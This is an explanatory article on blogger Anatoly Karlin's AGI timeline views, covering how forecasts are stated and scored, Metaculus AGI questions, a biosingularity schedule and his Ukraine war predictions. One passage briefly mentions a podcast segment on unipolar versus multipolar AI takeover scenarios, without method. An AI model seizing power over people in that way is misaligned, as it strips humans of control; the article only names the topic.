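# Anatoly Karlin's AGI timeline estimates and forecasting record

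## Who Anatoly Karlin is and how AGI forecasts are stated

Anatoly Karlin is a Russian-born blogger who writes about Russia, human intelligence and the future of technology. He is a transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to live longer and become more capable than their biology now allows. His subjects include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar system will arrive. Karlin's remarks on timelines are scattered across blogs, social media posts and podcasts, so judging them requires knowing where he has published and what a forecast has to contain.

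### Career and outlets

Karlin has a bachelor's degree in political economy from the University of California, Berkeley. The writer Razib Khan (2025) says in *Anatoly Karlin*, an episode of his podcast Unsupervised Learning, that Karlin lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for several years before moving back to Russia. Karlin has written about world politics and transhumanism since 2008, according to *Anatoly Karlin's Blog*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter. His early blog was first called Da Russophile and had become Sublime Oblivion by December 2009, when Global Voices, a site that collects and translates citizen media, pointed readers to an interview with him.

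Karlin began blogging in January 2015 at The Unz Review, an American website known for far-right and white nationalist writing. (The date comes from *Anatoly Karlin*, a hostile 2021 RationalWiki article.) In those years he wrote as a Russian nationalist opposed to American power, and in February 2022 he cheered on the invasion of Ukraine and misjudged how it would go. He then reversed many of these views. According to Khan, by January 2025 he sided with American cultural and technological progressivism and had endorsed Kamala Harris. Khan adds that Karlin stayed committed to transhumanism throughout, which suggests that his views on technology did not reverse along with his politics.

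His Substack newsletter has had several names, so finding an old statement means searching for all of them. The journalist Robert Wright (2024) linked to it as Nooceleration in a podcast interview, *Putin, AI, Ukraine, Crypto, the Noosphere, Futurism, and Other Stuff*. Nine months later, Khan called it Elite Human Capital, a phrase that the American writer Richard Hanania popularized. Reletter lists it as Anatoly Karlin's Blog, with 39 issues and two other authors, Roko and Elias Schlie, so a post there may not be Karlin's. AI is one of several subjects it covers, and the four most recent posts in Reletter's listing are about cryptocurrency, an election in Romania, the risk of extinction, and death.

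### How good each outlet is as a record

A dated essay is usually the best evidence of what someone believed, because it gives the reasoning along with the conclusion and the date shows what the author could have known. One example is Karlin's post on extinction, *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, which discusses why people may underrate such risks. A catastrophe that kills every observer leaves nobody to record it, so the past will seem safer to living observers than it really was. Karlin extends this idea to the near future, on the grounds that only worlds that survive go on to remember or simulate their own history. He links the argument to the strong self-sampling assumption, roughly the rule that a person should reason as if their present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments.

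The essay appears to date from around May 2025. Reletter gives it the same age in months as the post listed next to it, which is about Romania, where Nicușor Dan beat George Simion that month. Karlin also cross-posted the essay under the username akarlin to LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, so the two copies can be compared. The LessWrong copy is tagged "AI Timelines", which identifies its topic but doesn't show that it gives a timeline, since that would require naming an event and a date.

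Posts on X are more precisely dated than essays, but they are short. Someone who writes "AGI by 2030" in a reply rarely explains what would count as AGI or how sure he is, and the post he was answering may no longer be available. People can also delete their own posts. The posts that survive are often those that others quoted, and people tend to quote correct predictions and glaring mistakes.

Wright recorded his interview with Karlin on April 16, 2024. His timed list of topics gives just under nine minutes to "Unipolar vs multipolar AI takeover scenarios", meaning whether one AI system or several would end up in control. Further segments, for paying subscribers, cover whether the world can regulate AI wisely and what Karlin would do as "AI czar". The list is good evidence that they discussed these topics but poor evidence of Karlin's views, because the headings are Wright's and many are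 questions, such as "Is the 'bio-singularity' near?" Karlin uses "bio-singularity" to mean a runaway rise in human intelligence through genetic and other biological enhancement.

The Khan episode is harder to use because only the first 25 minutes of its hour and 17 minutes are free. Khan's written description covers the war, Karlin's travels, aging and the biosingularity, but includes no forecast about AI.

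Forecasting sites keep the most exact records of forecasts. On Metaculus, which Karlin has used, people enter probabilities for written questions, and the site stores the date of each entry.

### What a complete forecast contains

A complete AGI forecast includes a defined event, a date or range of dates, a probability, and the day the forecaster made it. If any of these is missing, a later reader has to guess it, and the forecast can look good or bad depending on the guess.

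One of Karlin's posts on another subject shows the difficulty. In "The Party's Over", an issue of his newsletter that Reletter excerpts, he recalls being optimistic about cryptocurrency when Bitcoin cost $25,500 to $30,000. With the price at $120,000, he writes, he has "earned the right to flip bearish". This gives a direction and a starting price but no target, deadline or probability, so a 10% dip the next week and a 90% collapse five years later could both count as confirmation. He is also describing his earlier optimism after the fact, so one would want to see the posts he wrote at the time before crediting it as a forecast.

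The hardest part of stating an AGI forecast is defining the event. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would reach certain milestones. The median answer was about 23 years away for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about 92 years away for every occupation becoming fully automatable. The answers are almost 70 years apart, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. Definitions that look precise also leave gaps. If AGI means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, someone still has to decide whether plumbing counts as knowledge work, since it requires both a great deal of knowledge and manual work.

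The probability is the part of a forecast that people most often leave out. Suppose three bloggers write on the same day in January 2024 and agree on what AGI means. Ivan writes "AGI by 2030" without a probability, Maria gives a median of 2030, and Oleg gives a 10% chance by 2030. Here, "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

Ivan gives no probability. His words imply certainty, though he may only mean "probably". Maria's median date is 2030, which means she sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by then and a 50% chance that it will arrive later, possibly decades later. Oleg thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2030, and his median could be 2045 or 2090. A careless journalist could still report that all three "see AGI by 2030".

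If 2030 ends without AGI, Ivan will have been wrong, Oleg will have got what he expected, and Maria will have been neither simply right nor simply wrong. The Brier score is a common way to measure this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If we treat Ivan as certain, the scores without AGI are 1 for Ivan, 0.25 for Maria and 0.01 for Oleg. If AGI arrives in time, they are 0, 0.25 and 0.81. One event is far too little to show who forecasts well, since Oleg would also score 0.01 without AGI if he had chosen his 10% at random, and scores only begin to be informative over dozens of questions.

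Unlike a claim that "AGI is coming soon," a probability also implies what betting odds the forecaster should consider fair. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by some date should consider a bet on it at three to one fair, losing $1,000 if it doesn't arrive by then and winning $3,000 if it does.

The date of a forecast matters most when the forecast is relative. "Within ten years" meant by 2025 when written in 2015, and by 2034 when written in 2024. A forecaster's median date can also move later without any change in her view. Suppose she thinks that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has a chance of just under 7% of arriving in each coming year. Her median is then ten years away, because a 93.3% chance of no AGI each year, compounded over ten years, is about one half. If she still holds this view a year later, her median is again ten years away, so the calendar date has moved back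 by a year. Critics will say that she keeps moving the date, and only a series of dated statements would show that her view has not changed.

Some forecasts also include a condition, such as "if no war or law gets in the way". The unconditional probability is usually lower because it includes the chance that a war or law does get in the way.

Published AGI forecasts are awkward to compare because they take different forms. *Timelines to AGI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, includes a Metaculus estimate of a 50% chance that a "weak AGI" will be publicly known by 2027. It also lists two ranges: 2028 to 2043, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with 90% confidence, and 2028 to 2053, from Geoffrey Hinton without a probability.

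Bengio may expect AGI later than the Metaculus users do, but his 90% range doesn't establish this because it doesn't give a median. If he splits the remaining 10% evenly, he gives a 5% chance to a date before 2028 and another 5% to a date after 2043, and his median could fall almost anywhere in between. Using the midpoint, about 2035, would attribute to him an estimate he didn't give. Hinton's range can't be compared with either forecast without a probability attached, since the same range is a much stronger claim at 95% confidence than at 50%. The Metaculus figure is also for a deliberately weaker kind of system, which one would expect to arrive first.

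### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Forecasters use two other terms that readers easily mistake for AGI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. PauseAI's page has a single question about how long people expect "AGI or superintelligent AI" to take, although the two could arrive at different times.

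AGI is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A single system in one laboratory could qualify as AGI. Transformative AI also requires companies to adopt the technology, which may mean building power plants and robots and getting past regulators. A forecaster might wait for something like years of 6% growth in world output before saying it had arrived. AGI could therefore exist for some time before the world changed much. A set of narrower systems could also remake the economy even if none of them could do everything a person can.

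People disagree about how long AGI would precede superintelligence. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, treats them as separate thresholds. He writes that many experts believe machines past the first threshold would be able to improve themselves in accelerating cycles, with superintelligence as the natural end of the process. He describes two broad routes from AGI to superintelligence, a "hard takeoff" that is swift and radical enough to break with all earlier history and a more gradual soft takeoff.

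The meaning of a timeline depends on whether the forecaster expects a hard or soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, superintelligence arrives soon after AGI, and the economic transformation may come after both. In a soft takeoff, decades can separate the two, with most of the transformation happening in between. So if a blogger forecasts superintelligence for 2040, then three years later forecasts AGI for 2030, he may have brought his timeline forward by a decade, or he may have always expected superintelligence to come ten years after AGI.

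## His AGI estimates before and after GPT-3

Searches found no dated AGI estimate by Karlin from before or after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. He may well have given one, most likely on his blogs or his X account. According to RationalWiki, he wrote about 1,700 posts for The Unz Review in the six years to March 2021, mostly about politics and "HBD" (human biodiversity, a label for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence). If that is right, AI was a minor subject for him in those years, although the RationalWiki article was written to expose his racial views and may leave out much of his other writing.

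It is therefore unclear whether GPT-3 or GPT-4 changed his mind. He was discussing both AI takeover and the biosingularity in April 2024, and Khan describes him as promoting the biosingularity in January 2025. A biosingularity would be another route to intelligence far above today's human level, and it could come first only if AGI came late. Karlin's interest in it may suggest that he expects AGI to come late, depending on how long the biological route would take and why someone might favor it.

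### How a biosingularity would work

The idea closely parallels the argument that AI could improve itself in accelerating cycles. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an essay by another writer, applies the same reasoning to people. Genetic engineering produces more intelligent people, some of whom become genetic engineers and do the work better than the people who engineered them. The next generation is then even more intelligent.

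Pearce includes AI in this loop in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He expects biohackers, people who experiment on biology outside the usual institutions, to find and fix faults in human genes using narrow AI, which is built for a limited kind of task. He also hopes for an end to aging and disease. Karlin may differ from both writers on the details.

The simplest method is embryo selection. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA, and implants the one with the best genetic score for some trait. One round raises intelligence fairly little. Suppose a score accounts for 10% of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the score has a standard deviation of √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 points, across the population. Embryos from the same parents vary less than strangers do, so the figure falls to about 3.4 among them. On average, the best of 10 embryos will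 be 1.54 standard deviations above the batch's mean, for an expected gain of about 5 IQ points. The best of 1,000 will be 3.24 above it, for an expected gain of about 11 points, so using a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain.

Repeating the process would have a much larger effect. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, combine these, and select again. A round might take months because no child has to be born between rounds, whereas a human generation takes more than 20 years. Ten rounds could in principle raise the score far above that of anyone alive.

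It is doubtful that intelligence would rise as far as the score. Researchers build such scores by comparing the DNA of people living today, none of whom has a genome like those that ten rounds of selection would produce. A score that works reasonably well between IQs of 80 and 130 could fail well before 200, and nobody would know until the children had grown up. Heavy selection could also favor variants that raise the score but cause harm it doesn't measure.

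Much of the technology doesn't exist yet. By late 2025, scientists had made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans. Gene editing could replace some of the selection, but making many edits reliably in one embryo is still very hard. A small program could use surrogate mothers, but large numbers of births would probably also require artificial wombs, and nobody had grown a mammal in one from fertilization to birth.

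Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. IVF and a surrogate cost roughly $100,000 per child in the United States, so $1 trillion a year would pay for 10 million children, more than twice the country's annual births. Companies are spending on roughly that scale on AI data centers.

### How late AGI would have to come

Time is the harder problem, since the children have to grow up. It seems reasonable to assume that the technology will take 15 to 30 years from the end of 2026 to come into wide use, because much of it works only in mice or not at all. The first large group would then be born between about 2041 and 2056. If they need at least 20 years before they contribute much to science, they would start between 2061 and 2076.

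Even that would only be the start of a biosingularity, because the enhanced people would then have to improve the technology and produce another generation. That generation would also need 20 years to grow up, whereas an AI company can train a new model in months. If the first group improved the method as soon as they started work, the people they designed would begin contributing between about 2081 and 2096.

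Biology would have an even chance of coming first only if a forecaster's median date for AGI were between 2061 and 2076, and that counts only the first group. A forecaster with an earlier median can still give biology some chance, but how much depends on the shape of the whole forecast. In a simple case, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that there is still no AGI after *t* years is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*m*, where *m* is the number of years from now to the median. The table gives this chance for the two dates, counting from the end of 2026.

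| Median date for AGI | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2061 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2036 | 9% | 3% |
| 2046 | 30% | 18% |
| 2061 | 50% | 37% |
| 2076 | 62% | 50% |

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI probably makes the figures in the top rows too low. Many people with short timelines think either current methods will lead to AGI within a few years, or something important is missing and AGI could take a very long time. Someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 20% chance that it takes a century has a median estimate before 2035, but still gives biology about a 20% chance of coming first.

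The definition of AGI matters at least as much. The two medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 2046 for every task and about 2115 for every occupation, fall on either side of the dates when the enhanced children would start work. A blogger could accept both medians and say truthfully that he expects the biosingularity to come before AGI, or after it, depending on which description he had in mind. (Both answers predate the AI progress of the past three years, so researchers asked today might well give earlier dates.)

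The biological schedule might also be too slow. If all the technology were ready today, the first children would turn 20 in about 2047. A few prodigies might do useful research at 15, which would bring the date forward to the early 2040s. A much earlier date would require enhancing adults. It's unclear how well this could work for intelligence, because many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is developing.

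AI could also speed up the laboratory work, as Pearce expects, but this would only do so much to help biological enhancement arrive before AGI. The children would still take as long to grow up. And an AI that could compress 30 years of reproductive biology into three would be doing much of the work of expert biologists, so it would probably be close to AGI itself.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both also run companies that gain from the claim. But Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark make the claim harder to dismiss. The benchmark requires an AI to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments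 without written instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

For biology to come first, Huang and Brockman would have to be wrong, and about 35 more years would have to pass without AGI. An ordinary slowdown wouldn't be enough. Either AI would have to keep failing at some large part of human intellectual work through decades of new methods and hardware, or something would have to stop people from building AGI, such as a lasting international ban or a war that destroyed the world's capacity to make advanced chips. A war on that scale would presumably set back genetic engineering too.

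### Whether promoting it implies a late date for AGI

Khan writes only that Karlin "promotes" a biosingularity, which does not show that Karlin expects one before AGI, since people can promote things they think will probably not happen in time. Predicting that a biosingularity will come first would imply a long timeline, at least for AGI in the sense used here.

One reason to do so is to hedge. If a forecaster's median for AGI is 2036 and the table is roughly right, biology has a 3% to 9% chance of coming first. That could justify a good deal of research, especially since far fewer people work in this area than on AI. The research would also have other benefits. Khan names combating aging as part of Karlin's transhumanism, and a treatment that adds healthy years to people's lives is worth having whenever AGI arrives.

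Another possible reason is fear of AI. Some people who favor enhancing human intelligence want it to come before advanced AI, so that more capable humans can work out how to make that AI safe. They could expect AGI very soon and therefore want governments to halt AI development for decades. They would then forecast AGI soon if nobody intervenes and much later if governments do.

I doubt that this plan is as safe as it sounds, and an argument against it comes from comparing the two kinds of mind.

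Developers can pause an AI, copy it, return it to an earlier version, and run thousands of tests on it before release. None of this is possible with a person, and an experiment on how genes affect someone's character takes about 20 years. Enhanced people would also be born with ordinary human motives, including self-interest and a liking for status, and everyone else would come to depend on their decisions. The advocates' best reply is that human values may be hard to reproduce in a machine, whereas enhanced humans would start with them. It also helps their case that the biological route is slow, since society would have a couple of decades to see how the first children turned out.

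A fourth possibility is that AGI comes first and helps bring about the biosingularity by doing the biological research. Transhumanists who want to become more capable themselves, not just own more capable machines, would still have reason to want the biosingularity. Karlin's interest in it is therefore compatible with almost any date for AGI.

### The April 2024 conversation with Robert Wright

Wright recorded a podcast conversation with Karlin 13 months after the release of GPT-4 and published it six days later, on April 22, 2024. The free part includes about nine minutes on whether the biosingularity is near, just before the segment on AI takeover. Karlin's answer about the biosingularity matters here because "near" could mean that either the laboratory methods or the enhanced adults are ten years away, and the second meaning would contradict the schedule above.

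The AI segment compares "unipolar" and "multipolar" takeovers. In a unipolar takeover, one system gains power, which is easier to imagine in a hard takeoff, where a lead of a few months could become decisive. In a multipolar takeover, several systems, perhaps built by rival companies or countries, gain power together and may compete or bargain with one another. Someone's view of which is more likely suggests how fast they expect AI to improve once it reaches human level, but not when they expect it to reach that level.

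The part for paying subscribers has about 14 more minutes on AI, including eight on whether AI can be controlled under capitalism. The four-minute "AI czar" segment is the most likely place to learn whether he wanted to slow AI down, and therefore whether any date he gave assumed that governments wouldn't intervene. The best place to start looking for a spoken AGI date is at 50:47 in the free recording, where the discussion of AI takeover begins.

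## Metaculus, and how his forecasts compare with events

When people quote "the Metaculus date" for AGI, they usually mean the median of the community prediction for one of two questions on the site. One asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI, and the other asks the same about the first general AI. Users spread their probability over future dates, and Metaculus combines their entries into the community prediction. The medians for the two questions were once 12 years apart, so it matters which one a writer means.

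### What each question requires

Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the weaker question on January 18, 2020. A single AI system has to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a human
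- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT math section, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", which rules out four specialized programs behind one interface. It should be able to explain its answer to a math problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game.

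Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the AGI question, which sets tasks that at least some people can do. Here a single system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, given suitable robot hardware
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers dozens of subjects
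- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first try

These conditions differ a lot from AGI in the sense used here. A system might pass all four and still be unable to do most office jobs, or it might do nearly all intellectual work and fail because no robot hand could fit the model's smaller parts. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though with only seven traders.

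Both questions also ask for a public announcement. A system that a company keeps to itself doesn't count, however capable it is.

### How the dates have moved

Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline* reports that the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away more recently. But it is a secondary summary and the data for 2020 are poor, so the 50-year figure is best treated as rough.

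Later figures are more reliable. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for October 2022, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* gives approximate medians for March 2023. The figures for February and March 2026 come from copies saved by Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus itself.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for AGI |
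|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | no figure |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | no figure |
| February 26, 2026 | no figure | April 2033 |
| March 20, 2026 | April 11, 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | no figure |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Neither question had resolved at the time of the last row.

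The median for the weaker question was about two years away in each of the figures from March 2023 to June 2026. Its date had kept moving later, much as it would if users kept giving the event a 30% chance of happening in each coming year. The AGI median stayed near 2033 from March 2023 to February 2026, so it came three years closer only because time passed. Both medians then moved earlier, the AGI one by more than two years within months.

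The median forecast for the weaker question was at one point October 18, 2025, but the question was still open after that date. One bettor in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the rule about a unified system. The question probably also stayed open because nobody has much incentive to run the test. The Loebner contest stopped after 2019, and a developer that trains on most of the public internet can hardly show that its model saw fewer than ten SAT exams. If so, the median partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the test or Metaculus to accept a substitute.

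The forecasts also have a wide spread around their medians. In the latest AGI forecast, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Another quarter falls after that, which people who quote only "2030" will probably leave out.

### Whether the dates fit together

In October 2022 the two forecasts were 12 years apart, and one objection was that this made them inconsistent. An AI that met the weaker conditions could converse like a person, do school mathematics and learn a game by looking at a screen. AI was improving quickly and might soon help with its own development, so 12 more years seemed too long to meet the remaining conditions. On this view, anyone who believed one date should have changed the other.

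Some gap between the two dates is justified, because the AGI question also requires a robot, and robotics has moved more slowly than language. A system could also meet the weaker conditions while being far from general. But Metaculus users evidently came to think that 12 years was too much. The gap was about eight years in March 2023 and is 38 months in the latest figures. Almost all of the change came from the AGI date, which moved from 2040 to 2030, while the date for the weaker question moved from 2028 to 2027.

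Metaculus also asks how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28.1. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 3, 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for AGI. It seems absurd that an AI far beyond the best humans would arrive before one that is merely general.

But the median of two delays in a row is usually longer than the sum of their medians, because a delay can't be shorter than zero but can be far longer than its median. Suppose the clock starts in August 2026, each event has a constant chance of happening each month, and the medians are 13 months for weak AGI and 28 months from there to superintelligence. The median for the whole wait is then about 48 months rather than 41, which brings superintelligence to August 2030. The users are much less certain about the second delay than this example assumes, since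 the middle half of their forecast runs from 8 to 117 months, and that extra uncertainty could remove the discrepancy altogether. The two forecasts also come from different crowds, with only 357 people answering the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for AGI.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many users forecast the written conditions and how many forecast their own idea of AGI. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. He was going by the question's name and not its conditions, which include exploring Montezuma's Revenge, something GPT-4 had not done. Metaculus users also expect only 39.7% of the US population to have jobs five years after AGI, down from about 60% now. A machine that can pass exams and build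 a model car wouldn't obviously reduce employment that much, so the 28 people who answered may be picturing something more capable.

Over 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, thought the dates gave no more information than a coin flip, which is too harsh as a judgment of the site. But the 64 questions had all resolved within a few years of opening, so the score doesn't measure how well the same users forecast an event that may be ten years away.

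### What Karlin's use of the site would be worth

Searches found no post in which Karlin cites either Metaculus date and no forecast under his name on either question. He may have cited the community date, adopted it, argued with it, or entered his own dates, and he would deserve very different credit for each.

Citing the Metaculus date is only reporting. If Karlin adopted it as his own forecast, his score would match the crowd's and would show nothing about his judgment except that he chose this crowd over others. That choice matters because forecasts differ widely between groups. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several groups around the end of 2022. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, gave a chance of about 1% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The forecasting group Samotsvety put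 AGI by 2030 at 31%. A blogger could have sounded like a skeptic or an enthusiast depending on which group's forecast he borrowed, without making any estimate himself.

In *Lessons from Forecasting the Ukraine War* (February 2022), Richard Hanania, the writer who popularized "elite human capital", compared his own probabilities of a Russian invasion by the end of the year with the Metaculus median.

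| Date in February 2022 | Metaculus | Hanania |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 65% |
| 16 | 60% | 78% |
| 19 | 76% | 90% |
| 21 | 83% | 95% |

Russia invaded on February 24. Hanania's average Brier score over the four days is 0.046 and the crowd's is 0.127. All four entries concern the same event, so they amount to one success, but the forecasts were his own. He stated a number each time, on a known date, and he took a real risk. If the troops had gone home, his average would have been 0.686 and the crowd's 0.467, so he would have lost by much more than he won by. An AGI forecast by Karlin would also need a stated number and a known date before anyone could score it.

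### AI at the end of 2026

Without a dated estimate from Karlin, current AI can only show which kinds of estimate would have failed by now.

An estimate that AI would still be far from expert intellectual work in 2026 would look wrong. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that same month, settling an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. AI is also taking over some of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

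Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got much worse results when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings.

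The results are compatible. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. There is no such check for whether a research report has picked out the most important finding. Most professional work is probably more like the report than the proof. OpenAI's figures are also uneven, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

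Robots are further behind. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, but in November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Driving is also a single skill that took many years of dedicated work, whereas the Metaculus question requires a general system that can read a manual and put together a scale model.

By the definition of AGI used here, a confident forecast of "AGI by 2025" was wrong, and so is one for 2026 unless AGI unexpectedly arrives in the last few weeks of the year. Someone who defined AGI as AI that can solve the hardest open problems in mathematics could claim to have been right.

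Most of the well-known short forecasts are not due yet. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in January 2025 expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who then thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei's range ends in January 2028 and Hassabis's in January 2030.

### What three years without AGI can show

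Each year without AGI is only weak evidence for the skeptics' view, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

In January 2024, Maria's median for AGI is seven years away and Pavel's is 17 years away. Both think AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year. Three years later there is no AGI, as both expected. Maria had given this outcome a 74% chance (0.5 raised to the power 3/7), and Pavel had given it an 88% chance (0.5 raised to the power 3/17).

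Pavel did slightly better than Maria, since he gave the outcome a probability 1.19 times as high as hers. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favor him by about 54 to 46. If AGI had arrived within the three years, the same reader should have favored Maria by about 69 to 31, because she had given that a 26% chance and he had given it 12%.

At this rate, it would take almost 40 years without AGI for the evidence to favor Pavel by ten to one. Real forecasts often put more of their probability on a particular decade, so in practice the evidence would build up faster. A forecaster who had given AGI a 90% chance of arriving within the three years would already have done much worse than Maria, who gave the actual outcome more than seven times the probability that he did.

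So even if someone finds an AGI estimate that Karlin made in 2023 or 2024, the fact that AGI hasn't arrived will be little evidence for or against it unless he was very confident of a very early date.

### His forecasts about Ukraine

Karlin's best-documented forecasts are about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and they include a clear success and a clear failure. On February 15, 2022, nine days before the invasion, he published "Regathering of the Russian Lands", an essay on why Russia should take Ukraine. Hanania lists it among three articles that convinced him something serious was coming. He adds that Karlin was the only other prominent skeptic of US foreign policy he knew of who thought war was even more likely than most people believed.

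Once the war began, Karlin predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week, but it did not. In the first days of fighting, the blogger Scott Alexander graded several commentators in Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* and gave Karlin a B-. He thought Karlin had been "totally right" about what Putin would do but was close to being wrong about Ukraine's resistance. He gave a C to the military strategist Edward Luttwak, who saw that Russia had too few troops for an easy conquest and concluded that Putin would not try.

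Many other forecasters made the same error as Karlin. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users gave Kyiv as much as a 90% chance of falling by April 1, and several days later they still gave it 69%. The city never fell. Karlin set a much tighter deadline than they did, which made his forecast riskier but easier to check. Alexander gave him credit for this and complained about other commentators who deliberately avoided claims specific enough to be proven wrong.

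Karlin was still discussing the mistake two years later, in a four-minute segment of his 2024 podcast with Wright titled "Anatoly: I underestimated Russia's incompetence". Wright's title leaves out half of the error, because Russia's failure to take Kyiv depended on how hard Ukrainians fought as well as on how badly the Russian army performed.

Karlin correctly predicted the invasion but was wrong about a collapse within one week. His biosingularity prediction can't be judged yet, and may never be if he gave it no date. His AGI estimates can't be judged until someone finds one. Searches also found no yearly list of predictions that he had scored himself. Such a list would be better evidence than two famous predictions about one war.

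Karlin's record on Ukraine has only a little bearing on his AI forecasts. He knew Russian politics well and had read Putin's intentions correctly, but this didn't help him judge the fighting in the same war, and there is even less reason to expect it to help with machine learning. His willingness to set a short deadline and later admit a mistake could carry over more easily, since it depends more on habit than on knowledge of a subject.

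Drawing a lesson about AI from Karlin's mistakes is also risky. One could argue that he overrated a powerful institution's plans, and so would overrate those of AI companies. Hanania drew a similar kind of lesson from Afghanistan. In 2021 he gave the Taliban a 55% chance of taking Kabul by the end of the year, and they took it in August. After seeing one American-backed government collapse, he expected Ukraine's to collapse too, and he now thinks he probably learned too much from Afghanistan.
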